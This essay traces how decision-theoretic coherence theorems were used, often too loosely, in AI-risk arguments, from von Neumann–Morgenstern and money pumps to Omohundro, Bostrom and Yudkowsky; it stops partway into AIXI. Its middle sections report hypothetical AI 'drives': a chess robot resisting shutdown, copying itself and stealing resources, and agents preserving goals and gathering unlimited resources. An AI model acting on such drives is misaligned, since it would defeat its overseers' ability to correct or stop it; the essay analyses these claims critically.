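# How idealizing assumptions in decision theory were dropped in arguments about AI risk

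## Background: what the theorems of rational choice assume

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, when the outcome is uncertain. Its central concept is expected utility, the sum of the values an agent gives to an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by that outcome's probability. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1738. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) introduces it with a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. The bet is worth £3 on average, which is half of £10 minus half of £4. Because people care about more than money, the theory replaces pounds with utilities, numbers representing how desirable the agent finds each outcome. Since agents rarely know the true chances, the probabilities are usually their own degrees of belief.

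The standard argument that anyone's choices should follow this formula is based on a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obey certain axioms exactly when they can be described as maximizing some quantity. Economists and philosophers have used such theorems since the 1940s. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have also used them, since 2007, to forecast how very capable machines will behave.

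The agents in these proofs are idealized. An idealization is an assumption known to be false of the real system but used to make a model easier to work with or understand. For example, decision theory assumes that agents can compare any two options and have unlimited time to think. Whether a conclusion about an AI follows from one of these theorems depends on whether the AI meets the theorem's conditions, or comes close enough.

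### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the best known of these results in their 1944 book on the theory of games, and added the full derivation as an appendix to the second edition. Their agent chooses between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. The agent's preferences between lotteries have to satisfy four axioms, which Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state in their modern form:

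1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Take a patient offered one treatment that promises twenty more years in middling health and another that promises fifteen in good health. A patient who can rank the two satisfies the axiom. So does one who finds them exactly equal. A patient who cannot rank them, and still could not if one treatment came with an extra week of life, violates it.
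2. Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who breaks this rule. One lump of sugar more or less makes no difference to the taste, so between neighbouring cups this person picks the one with less sugar: one lump over two, two over three. But the difference between one lump and three is noticeable, and there the sweeter cup wins.
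3. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was. Someone who would rather see a film than a concert would also rather hold a ticket for "film if the coin lands heads, stay home if tails" than one for "concert if heads, stay home if tails".
4. Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed. Most people prefer £10 to nothing, and nothing to being hit by a car. They will still cross a quiet street to pick up a £10 note. In formal terms, if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

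The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a number u(o) for each outcome o such that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X. This covers lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. To extend it to infinitely many, as Gustafsson points out, one has to add a further axiom.

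Utilities can be derived from a person's choices. Suppose a woman prefers £100 to £40 and £40 to nothing. We can arbitrarily assign utility 1 to £100 and utility 0 to nothing. She is then offered either £40 for certain or a gamble that pays £100 or nothing. She takes the gamble if the chance of winning is 90%, takes the £40 if it is 30%, and is indifferent if it is 60%. Continuity guarantees that some probability makes her indifferent, and that probability fixes the utility of £40 at 0.6.

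Her utility of 0.6 for £40, on a scale where nothing is 0 and £100 is 1, also determines choices she has not yet faced. Suppose she can have either a half chance of £40 or a quarter chance of £100. The expected utilities are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, so she takes the half chance of £40, even though the other ticket pays more on average (£25 against £20). This step relies on independence. She values £40 as much as a 60% chance of £100, so she values a half chance of £40 as much as a 30% chance of £100, which is better than a 25% chance. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Her choices would be the same if nothing were set at 32, £100 at 212 and £40 at 140.

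Under the theorem, a single utility function describes an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the axioms. Neither the premises nor the conclusion is about losing money, competing or surviving, so it takes a separate argument to show that an agent is worse off for breaking an axiom. Bales distinguishes a system that stores probabilities and utilities and multiplies them from one whose choices merely look as if it did, and the theorem supports only the second, weaker description.

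### The money pump

The usual argument for the missing step is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. The simplest kind involves three goods. A man owns a mug. He prefers a pen to the mug, a scarf to the pen and the mug to the scarf, and he will pay a penny to swap any of these goods for the one he prefers. He pays a trader a penny to swap the mug for the pen, another to swap the pen for the scarf, and a third to swap the scarf for the mug. He now owns the mug he started with and is three pence poorer, and the trader can begin again. If he had refused every offer, he would have the mug and the three pence. He has followed a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

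Gustafsson traces the example to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. A university offers a new recruit a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit puts prestige first when the salaries are close and money first when they are far apart, so the recruit's preferences form a cycle. In Gustafsson's retelling, the dean charges $20 for each change of contract and makes $60 each time the recruit completes the cycle.

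The man with the mug can escape this pump by looking ahead. He lost money because he treated each offer as though it were the last. If he knows the whole schedule and reasons backwards, he sees that once he held the scarf, he would pay to get the mug. Accepting the scarf would therefore leave him with the mug and three pence poorer, and he would rather keep the pen. He stops at the pen, having paid a penny for something he prefers to the mug. Gustafsson agrees that foresight blocks the standard version. He also holds that a convincing pump has to let the agent know the set-up in advance, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. His own argument uses other sequences of offers, designed to exploit an agent that looks ahead.

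Money-pump arguments assume that if an agent prefers one thing to another, it would give up some amount, perhaps tiny, to get it. They don't work against an agent that refuses on principle to pay for anything. Gustafsson argues that there are compelling money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but that the argument for continuity is only almost a money pump. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his argument for independence assumes both, so anyone who rejects his argument for completeness also removes a premise from the other two.

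### Choices over time

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent compares final outcomes. AI researchers more often study agents that act repeatedly, and their standard model is the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between listed states by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. For a delivery robot in an office, the states are the squares of floor it can occupy, the actions are its moves, and a table gives the chance of arriving at each square after each move. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the robot's present square and its move, not on how it got there.

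A discount factor, usually written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. Suppose the robot can collect 5 points now and stop, or travel for two steps and collect 8. If γ is 0.9, the later reward counts for 8 × 0.81 = 6.48, so the robot does better to travel. If γ is 0.7, it counts for 3.92, so the robot does better to take the 5. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do in every state, and it is optimal for a given reward function if no other policy does better. In this example, changing γ changed the optimal policy even though the building and the rewards stayed the same.

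Many researchers treat reward as utility, following what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, the idea that an agent's goals amount to maximizing the expected total of a single number it receives over time. Shakerinava and colleagues identify the assumptions this requires by applying the axioms to whole sequences of events. Without further conditions, two sequences that differ in a single event could have unrelated values, so the axioms alone don't guarantee that a sequence's value is a sum of rewards.

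One condition that helps is memorylessness, which means that past events do not affect what the agent prefers to happen next. It is easy to violate. If a parent has one sweet to give out today and another tomorrow, and wants Ann and Ben to have one each, then who the parent wants to get tomorrow's sweet depends on who got today's. For the usual constant discount factor, Shakerinava and colleagues use a different condition, on how the agent weighs earlier events against later ones. The value of a sequence is then the reward for its first event plus γ times the value of the rest. A single discounted reward therefore assumes both the four axioms and a further condition on how the agent weighs events over time.

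The model also assumes a fixed option set, meaning that the modeller's list of states and actions is complete, given in advance, known to the agent and correctly divided up.

### What the theorists said about their own assumptions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern kept the completeness axiom, but granted in their book that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither rank two alternatives nor call them equally desirable. Robert Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought all of them were inaccurate about real people, but he found this one hard to accept even as an ideal, because some choices are so hypothetical that the person will never face them and others are too complex for intuition to settle. He imagined someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee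 and a 25% chance of tea, has the opposite preference when the odds are reversed, and will not name the exact odds at which the preference switches. He doubted that rationality requires such a person to name them.

The cocoa drinker can have a preferential gap, a lack of preference between two options that remains even after one of them is slightly improved. By contrast, the statistician Leonard Savage noted in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published 1954) that if a person is truly indifferent between two acts, an arbitrarily small bonus added to either should tip the decision.

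In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) showed that much of the theory still holds without completeness. There is still a utility function that gives the higher number to whichever lottery the agent prefers. But one lottery can have a higher number than another even when the agent has no preference between them, so preferences can't be inferred from the numbers alone. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated and needed either a stronger continuity-like assumption or a preference order defined by a finite number of linear functions.

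*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, replaces the single utility function with a set of them. The agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when every function in the set ranks X at least as high. If X scores 3 and 1 on two of these functions and Y scores 1 and 3, the functions disagree, so the agent has no preference between them. If X's scores rise to 3 and 1.5, the agent still has no preference, which makes this a preferential gap.

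Savage had guessed that giving up completeness would lead into "a blind alley", losing much power and gaining little realism, though he added that it would take an enthusiastic exploration to find out. He was partly right about the loss of power, because where the functions disagree, the preferences alone do not determine what the agent will do, and an observer needs more information to predict it. But the agent's behavior is still far from arbitrary, since it has definite preferences wherever all its functions agree.

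Continuity can also be dropped. The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences which satisfy the other three axioms still have an expected-utility description, but it uses lists of numbers instead of single numbers. Two lists are compared by their first entries, then by their second entries if the first tie, and so on. Shakerinava and colleagues give the example of a designer who regards one outcome as so unsafe that any chance of it, however small, is worse than any safe alternative. If A and B are both safe and A is better than B, then A mixed with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than B, while A alone is still better. No mixture of A and the unsafe outcome is exactly as good as B, so continuity fails.

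In their example, an agent has four moves, and leaving certain states carries a 10% chance of something unsafe. From one starting point, it goes left because that is safer, giving up a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward. Both choices are orderly, but no single numerical reward could represent the agent's preferences.

Savage was most cautious about the scope of his theory, which derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences. Rather than crossing bridges when one comes to them, the agent follows the proverb "Look before you leap" and chooses, once and in advance, a plan that covers every contingency. Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by Savage's son, quotes his admission that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play chess this way. He therefore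 meant the theory for "small worlds", artificially simplified problems in which a person really can look ahead to every possibility. He could offer no criteria for choosing a small world, and thought it might be a matter of judgment and experience. Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) reports that he called applying the theory anywhere else "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous".

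Savage gives an example of what can go wrong inside a small world. Before a picnic, someone must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket and can't afford both. If the outcomes are owning the suit and owning the racket, the person prefers the suit at first, then prefers the racket on learning that there will be no water nearby. The preference between outcomes seems to change with the facts, which Savage's axioms forbid. Savage replied that the buyer has described the problem wrongly. Buying the suit is an act, and the outcomes are things like swimming with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. Preferences between outcomes described this way don't change with the facts, but the axioms don't determine which description is right.

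The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, made a related argument against menu-independence, the assumption that a preference between two options does not depend on what else is on offer. A dinner guest who sees one apple left in a fruit basket politely takes nothing, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Under menu-independence these choices are inconsistent, because the guest chooses nothing over the apple when those are the only options, but the apple over nothing when a second apple is added. The choices are consistent with good manners, since the guest is following the rule that it is impolite to take the last apple.

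Savage's remedy would work here if "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving another" count as different outcomes. But an observer must already know that the guest cares about manners to draw that distinction. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

The theorems also assume unbounded time, in that either the agent has unlimited computation or its results are judged over an unlimited future. Savage compared his axioms to those of logic and observed that a person who believed everything the axioms of mathematics imply could recite the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. From the 1950s on, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, developed an alternative that accounts for the limits on thinking. He argued that real choosers have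 limited information and computing power, so they search only until they find an option that is good enough.

### Describing, advising and predicting

How much these reservations matter depends on what the axioms are used for. Savage distinguished between using them empirically, as a theory of how people and animals behave, and normatively, as a standard of consistency like logic. He thought they were crude and shallow as a description of behavior, though practical within limits. The evidence supports his view. The French economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s that many people would rather have $1 million for certain than an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million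 removed from each, so this switch in preference violates the independence axiom.

Failures like that do not refute the axioms as advice, and Savage mainly wanted them as advice, to police his own decisions. But he admitted that he did not see how to refute a critic who accepts logic but says that the axioms offend against personal taste. He could only report that when he caught himself with a cycle of preferences, he felt uncomfortable, much as he did on finding a contradiction in his beliefs, and that it was not hard to reverse one of the preferences.

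A third use is to predict what a future machine will do, and Bales says explicitly that this is the use at stake in AI. An economist who describes shoppers with a utility function can check the description against what they buy. A forecaster cannot check a machine that does not exist yet, and so needs some independent reason to expect it to satisfy the axioms. A proof that violations are irrational is not enough, because the machine may be irrational or may never meet a trader who could exploit it. Similarly, even if a preferential gap is perfectly rational, developers may train it away because customers want a quick answer. Bales warns that money-pump results may depend on assumptions that are true of ideally rational agents but false of AI.

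### The argument about AI in its bare form

The coherence argument is the argument that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies and will therefore act as if maximizing expected utility. Bales credits the first sketch to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in 2007 and 2008, and its development to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, from 2015. He reduces it to three premises:

1. Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, one can offer an agent that violates it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
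2. Avoidance: advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way. Developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and a system open to such losses is to that extent incompetent.
3. Informativeness: knowing that a system acts as if maximizing expected utility helps people to predict what it will do.

If exploitability and avoidance both hold, advanced AI will satisfy the four axioms, and by the representation theorem it will act as if maximizing expected utility. Strictly, that completes the argument, but Bales adds informativeness because an abstract model of a machine's behaviour is of little use unless it yields practical predictions. He also notes that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced than this version.

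## 2007 to 2017: from axioms to the claim that capable AI must maximize expected utility

When Omohundro sketched the premise that Bales calls exploitability, his company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build software that could rewrite itself. He wanted to predict what such software would be like after many rounds of rewriting, and he thought von Neumann and Morgenstern had supplied the answer. But the classical proofs start from a list of axioms, and as he explained in a September 2007 talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, it is hard to argue that a machine with a complicated history will obey any particular list. He thought it was a much stronger argument to show that a machine that breaks the axioms ends up worse off.

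He gave the full argument in a paper of the same year, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, where he promised to derive expected utility from "a lack of vulnerabilities" instead of from axioms. He defined a vulnerability as anything that uses up an agent's resources without any benefit by the agent's own standards. These resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and almost any goal requires some of them. For the derivation, he had to find a loss that follows from breaking each of the four axioms.

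### From "no cycles" to a full ranking

Omohundro starts with choices whose results the agent knows in advance. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley drives from Palo Alto to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto, spending time and fuel to end up where they started. The preferences are circular, as in the mug, pen and scarf example, but here the person loses without a trader exploiting them.

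The example gives a good reason to expect an agent without vulnerabilities to have no cycles in its preferences. Omohundro needs more than that, because a utility function puts every option on one scale. A driver who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco but can't rank Palo Alto against either has no cycle and wastes no fuel, yet no utility function fits these preferences. It would have to give Palo Alto the same number as Berkeley and the same number as San Francisco, since the driver has no preference in either case. Berkeley and San Francisco would then have equal numbers, even though the driver prefers Berkeley. These preferences violate completeness, which Omohundro relies on at this step without naming it.

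The same step also fails to establish transitivity. Suppose the driver prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto and Berkeley to San Francisco, but has no preference between Berkeley and Palo Alto. These preferences contain no cycle, but they aren't transitive, because transitivity requires the driver to prefer Berkeley to Palo Alto. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who examined the paper in 2023, found that Omohundro mistakes a lack of cycles for transitivity and then assumes that any transitive relation is a complete ranking.

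The slip is easy to make because ruling out cycles does give transitivity if an agent strictly prefers one option in every pair. If such an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C, since preferring C to A would complete a cycle. Omohundro's argument therefore works for an agent that already ranks all its options, but it gives no reason to think that an agent will rank them all.

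### Roulette wheels and horse races

The next two cases involve uncertainty, one with known odds, as in roulette, and one with odds the agent must estimate, as at a horse race. Omohundro says that vulnerabilities here take the form of "Dutch bets", which most writers call a Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent will accept and that together lose it money whatever happens. Suppose a woman will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells her both collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains.

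*Notes on selected topics in decision-making under uncertainty* (Border 2016) states the general theorem that either the prices of an agent's bets obey the rules of probability or some combination of bets guarantees a profit to the person on the other side. The theorem connects a sure loss with inconsistency only in the prices of bets, and so in how strongly the agent believes things. The woman could correct her prices and still be unable to say whether she would rather live in Berkeley or Palo Alto.

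Expected utility also requires independence and continuity. Omohundro described his argument about choice with known odds as a simpler variant of one the economist Jerry Green published in 1987. As Thornley points out, Green assumed every axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem except independence, for which he claimed to offer "only a qualified bolstering".

Omohundro's argument omits continuity. The driving example doesn't show that a designer who rejects any added chance of an unsafe outcome would lose anything. Repairing all of the argument's other steps would still allow agents with that preference. Readers of LessWrong, the forum where much of the later discussion took place, could have learned this from the 2010 post *VNM expected utility theory*, which had a section on Hausner's version of the theory.

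Omohundro then presented his conclusion in talks as the content of the classical theorem. In October 2007, in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, he said that the "basic content" of the expected utility theorem was that an agent which does not act as if it maximizes expected utility is vulnerable to losing resources for nothing. He repeated this in March 2008 at a conference in Memphis, in a talk he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), and traced the theorem from von Neumann to its extension by "Aumann and others in the early '60s". Aumann helped extend it in 1963 to cases where the agent has to supply its own probabilities, a year after he published his paper on how to do without completeness.

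### From rationality to "drives"

A vulnerability helps predict how a system will behave only if something removes it. Omohundro illustrated this with a bird that attacked its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for hours, then came back every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors did not live among shiny bumpers. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself can look for every way it might waste resources and fix each one before it causes a loss.

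In the Memphis talk, Omohundro said that a self-improving system would have an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", and that perfect economic rationality is the limit of this process. He then asked the audience to assume that all AIs want to be rational, and he did not use the caveat about resources in what followed.

In *The basic AI drives*, the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008) described a chess robot that resists being turned off because it can't win games while it is off. It also copies itself onto other machines and steals resources to help it win. He argued that such "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for designers to prevent them. He also allowed exceptions to the claim that a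 system will protect its utility function. A system might delete parts of the function it never expects to use in order to save valuable memory. It might also deliberately acquire a taste for revenge, and let others see it, to deter attacks, an exception he credited to Carl Shulman.

In the Memphis talk, Omohundro also went beyond the theorem, which supports only the claim that a system acts "as if" it maximizes expected utility. He said it was critical for a system to represent its utility function explicitly and keep it safe, since a single change to it would change everything the system did afterwards. That may be good engineering advice for a system that works this way, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Forum readers sometimes made the same mistake. In an undated exchange on LessWrong, one wrote that by the theorem our AI "has to have a utility function", and another corrected the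 claim.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a similar prediction without relying on the theorem. He argued for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge such as hunger. He noted that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, even though doing so is useful for almost any goal they might have.

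Bostrom argued directly that an agent with a goal that extends into the future can, in many situations, do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. This argument applies even to an agent that can't rank every pair of options, as long as it has such a goal. Bostrom also considered money pumps and concluded that they give agents no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency in their beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being somewhat inconsistent and saves the effort of checking. He wrote that a standard result, that information can never have negative value, depends on idealizations that are often false, such as the assumption that agents cannot see into one another's minds.

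Expected utility does matter to one of Bostrom's examples, in which an agent's goal is only to make 32 paperclips. An agent that maximizes expected utility could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check slightly raises the probability of success, so if checking sacrifices nothing else the agent values and it has no better use for the resources, it never stops. An agent that searched only until the result was good enough, as Simon described, would stop. Bostrom's argument that an agent would want some resources therefore needs little from decision theory, but his argument that it would want unlimited resources for such a modest goal depends on the agent being a maximizer.

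Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a much wider readership. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the same year, cites Omohundro for the claim that nearly all goals are easier to meet with more resources. It also cites Bostrom's book in arguing that most goals would put a superintelligent agent at odds with human interests. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* stipulates that the AI under discussion has a utility function over states of affairs, unlike the reward-seeking programs of the time. This is an assumption made for the discussion rather than a prediction about which machines people will build.

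### Yudkowsky's argument from optimization

Yudkowsky gave the argument a different basis in 2015 in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. "Coherent" here means consistent with probability theory and expected utility. He borrowed Omohundro's cycle, with a $50 taxi ride between each pair of cities, so that a full circuit costs $150. Then he asked what would eliminate this circling. The programmers would not want to pay for the taxis. A training process that rewards good results would favor systems that stayed put, and the system itself might notice that its money was disappearing. Each of these pressures comes from the wasted money, and none requires anyone to know decision theory or think the circling irrational.

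Yudkowsky's conclusion is also more modest than Omohundro's. Perfect consistency takes too much computation for any real machine. For example, a machine may give a mathematical statement a low probability, then hear of a useful intermediate step and give a higher probability to the statement and the step both being true, which probability theory forbids. Yudkowsky accepted that advanced machines would make such errors, but he expected that humans would be unable to predict any large inconsistency. He reasoned that if a person can foresee a damaging mistake, the machine can also foresee it with little computation and remove it. He therefore explicitly dropped the assumption of unbounded time and kept a version of the conclusion that does not depend on it.

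The entry lists many caveats. Some designs might escape the argument, and there might be a better, undiscovered alternative to expected utility. A system might become powerful by applying sheer computing power to fixed algorithms, without the kind of optimization that removes waste. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival will have undergone strong, general optimization. He also warned that no method of building AI safely should rely on assuming coherence unless it has further safeguards.

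One of his loopholes was that some inconsistencies might do an agent no harm, so there would be no reason to spend computing power on removing them. The main question in the 2023 dispute was whether preferential gaps are harmless in this way.

### The hospital budget

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is the best-known statement of the view. Its main example, taken from a psychology experiment, is a hospital administrator named Robert who can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other hospital needs. Most participants in the experiment were angry at Robert for even considering the choice, because they felt that nobody should put a price on a life.

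Yudkowsky supposes that Robert wants only to save as many lives as he can with $100 million. A new dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save three lives. The liver costs $1 million and will save one. If Robert pays for the liver and turns down the machine, he could do the reverse, save two more people and have $900,000 left over. The only way to avoid such mistakes is to buy the options that save the most lives per dollar and turn down the rest. His spending will then look as if he had set a price on a life, such as $500,000, and applied it everywhere, even if he never thought of such a number. Yudkowsky mentions some exceptions, such as a very good option that costs more than the whole budget.

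Suppose Robert values some lives more than others. In one department he gives up eight elderly patients to save two children, and in another he gives up one child to save two elderly patients. These exchange rates don't match, so he could rearrange his spending to save more people in one group and no fewer in the other. To avoid this waste, he must again act as if every life had a consistent relative value. Yudkowsky calls the unit of value a "utilon" and the rule that assigns it a utility function.

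The hospital example is the strongest form of the coherence argument because it needs no bookmaker or trader. Robert saves fewer lives than he could simply because he spends badly. Anyone who divides limited resources between several ends is in the same position, including a machine that has to divide its computing time. The example therefore answers critics who often object that nobody will be around to run a money pump on a superintelligence.

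The example shows less about Robert's preferences, though. Suppose two budgets are both free of waste. One saves 10 children and 20 elderly patients, and the other saves 12 children and 14 elderly patients. Robert may be unable to say which is better, even if the first budget is changed to save one more elderly patient. In that case, he has a preferential gap between the two budgets. If he picks the first, an observer can say that he acted as if a child's life were worth less than three elderly lives, and if he picks the second, that it was worth more. The observer can find a relative value to fit either choice afterward, but nobody could have used it to predict the choice. Robert didn't need to rank the two budgets to avoid waste.

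Yudkowsky applies the same method to probability. Suppose someone buys and sells $1 tickets on one event at 60 cents, and on a second event at 70 cents, with the 70 cents refunded if the first event doesn't happen. A ticket that pays only if both events happen should then cost 42 cents (0.6 × 0.7). If this person prices it at 20 cents, a trader can sell them ten of each of the first two tickets, buy ten of the third, and make at least $1 whatever happens. For the independence axiom, he uses a version of Allais's gambles. A player pays a penny to set a switch to the riskier gamble before a coin toss, and another penny to set it back once the toss has gone the right way. The player has then spent two cents to return the switch to where it started.

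Yudkowsky compares the theorems about bets, beliefs and rules for acting on evidence to many spotlights shining on the same mathematical structure, because they all point to probabilities and utilities. He says no rival theory has comparable support. He offers expected utility as an "interim answer" about how an advanced machine might look to us, at least approximately. In the main text he says that failing to fit expected utility "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". That universal claim would need a theorem, but he acknowledges in a footnote that the essay contains no real coherence theorem, only intuitive arguments that one ought to exist. In another footnote he allows for someone who is exactly indifferent between two pizzas, but he doesn't consider someone who can't compare them.

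### What the cited theorems prove

For a proof, Yudkowsky refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he calls "the real argument" but says he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. To illustrate the idea, suppose a man can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or wait indoors, and doesn't know whether it will rain. Taking the umbrella is worth 8 to him in rain and 5 in dry weather, going without it is worth 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather, and waiting is worth 3 in rain and 6 in dry weather. If he tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, going out is worth 4 on average in rain and 7.5 in dry weather, which is better than waiting in both cases. Waiting is therefore dominated, and it isn't the best choice at any probability of rain. The other two options are undominated, and each is best at some probabilities. Taking the umbrella is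 best if the chance of rain is above 5/13, or about 38%, and going without it is best if the chance is lower.

Wald's theorem generalizes this to rules for acting on observations. If there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the agent may randomize, a rule is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of positive probabilities. This comes closer than any other cited theorem to what the coherence argument needs, because it derives expected utility maximization from dominance. But Wald derives only the man's probabilities and takes his utilities as given, so the theorem can't show that an agent must have utilities, and it doesn't apply to someone who can't compare getting wet with staying in.

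In 2023, Thornley checked every result that people had called a coherence theorem. He found that none of them proves that an agent which can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.

| Result | What it proves | What it assumes | The claim it was cited for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences between lotteries fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | Known probabilities | Agents that don't maximize expected utility lose resources |
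| Savage | Preferences that satisfy his axioms fit expected utility, with probabilities derived from the preferences | Completeness, and a fixed list of states and outcomes | The same, for agents that must judge the odds themselves |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | A similar result for preferences between propositions | Its own axioms, including completeness | General support for the coherence argument |
| Dutch books | Betting prices or updates that break the rules of probability allow a sure loss | The agent will bet at its stated prices | Probability theory, and sometimes expected utility as well |
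| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Conditions on belief; it does not deal with preferences | An example of a coherence theorem |
| Complete class | Undominated rules are those that maximize expected utility for some probabilities | A numerical utility for each act in each state | Agents that avoid dominated strategies maximize expected utility |

The first three results do not involve losses. Dutch books do, but they concern only belief, and Yudkowsky's 2015 entry accurately cites them as support for probability theory. The theorems' agreement is also weaker evidence than the spotlight picture suggests, because they have different starting points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern used objective chances, while Savage and Richard Jeffrey used degrees of belief.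 Several of the theorems reach expected utility, but those all assume that the agent can compare its options, so their agreement is not independent evidence for that assumption.

Some writers in the same circles kept the conditions. In *On expected utility*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes such results as showing that your choices meet certain conditions if and only if you act like an expected-utility maximizer, and he leaves readers to judge the conditions. Forum readers had also raised parts of Thornley's objection years earlier. The 2010 LessWrong post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* points out that we can always decline a wager in real life, though it suggests treating wagers as stand-ins for any decision under uncertainty. Another reader, in a thread that began before the audit, objected that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given, so it can't explain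 why we should expect to find agents that use them.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Thornley that he had been making the same basic point since 2018, when he argued that no coherence argument shows an AI must have preferences at all. He also thought it was wrong to say that no coherence theorems exist, and he proved a small one. It concerns an agent that can name, for any two possible worlds, the price it would pay to move from one to the other, and that never loses money on a round trip. If this agent would pay to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, someone would have to pay it to go back to the first, or the round trip would cost it money.

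Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles, which is less than expected utility requires. Shah agreed, and had already pointed out that the proof assumed completeness, since his agent has a price for every move. They agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Shah thought that nobody can list every assumption when putting a theorem into plain English, and that writers need to mention only the ones readers may doubt. That standard is reasonable, but it requires mentioning completeness, which Aumann had doubted in 1962.

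## 2005 to 2024: results that assume unlimited computing time

Yudkowsky's 2015 argument did not assume unlimited computation, but AI risk researchers of the time were also using AIXI, a theory that depends on it. AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world and acts in it as well as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and developed it in a 2005 book.

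Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent starts with its probabilities, whereas AIXI has to work them out. As Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes it, the agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. It treats every computer program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis about the world. It discards the programs that don't fit what it has seen so far and gives each of the others a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that simple explanations count for more. It then follows the policy π with the highest value of

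V(π) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(π, q),

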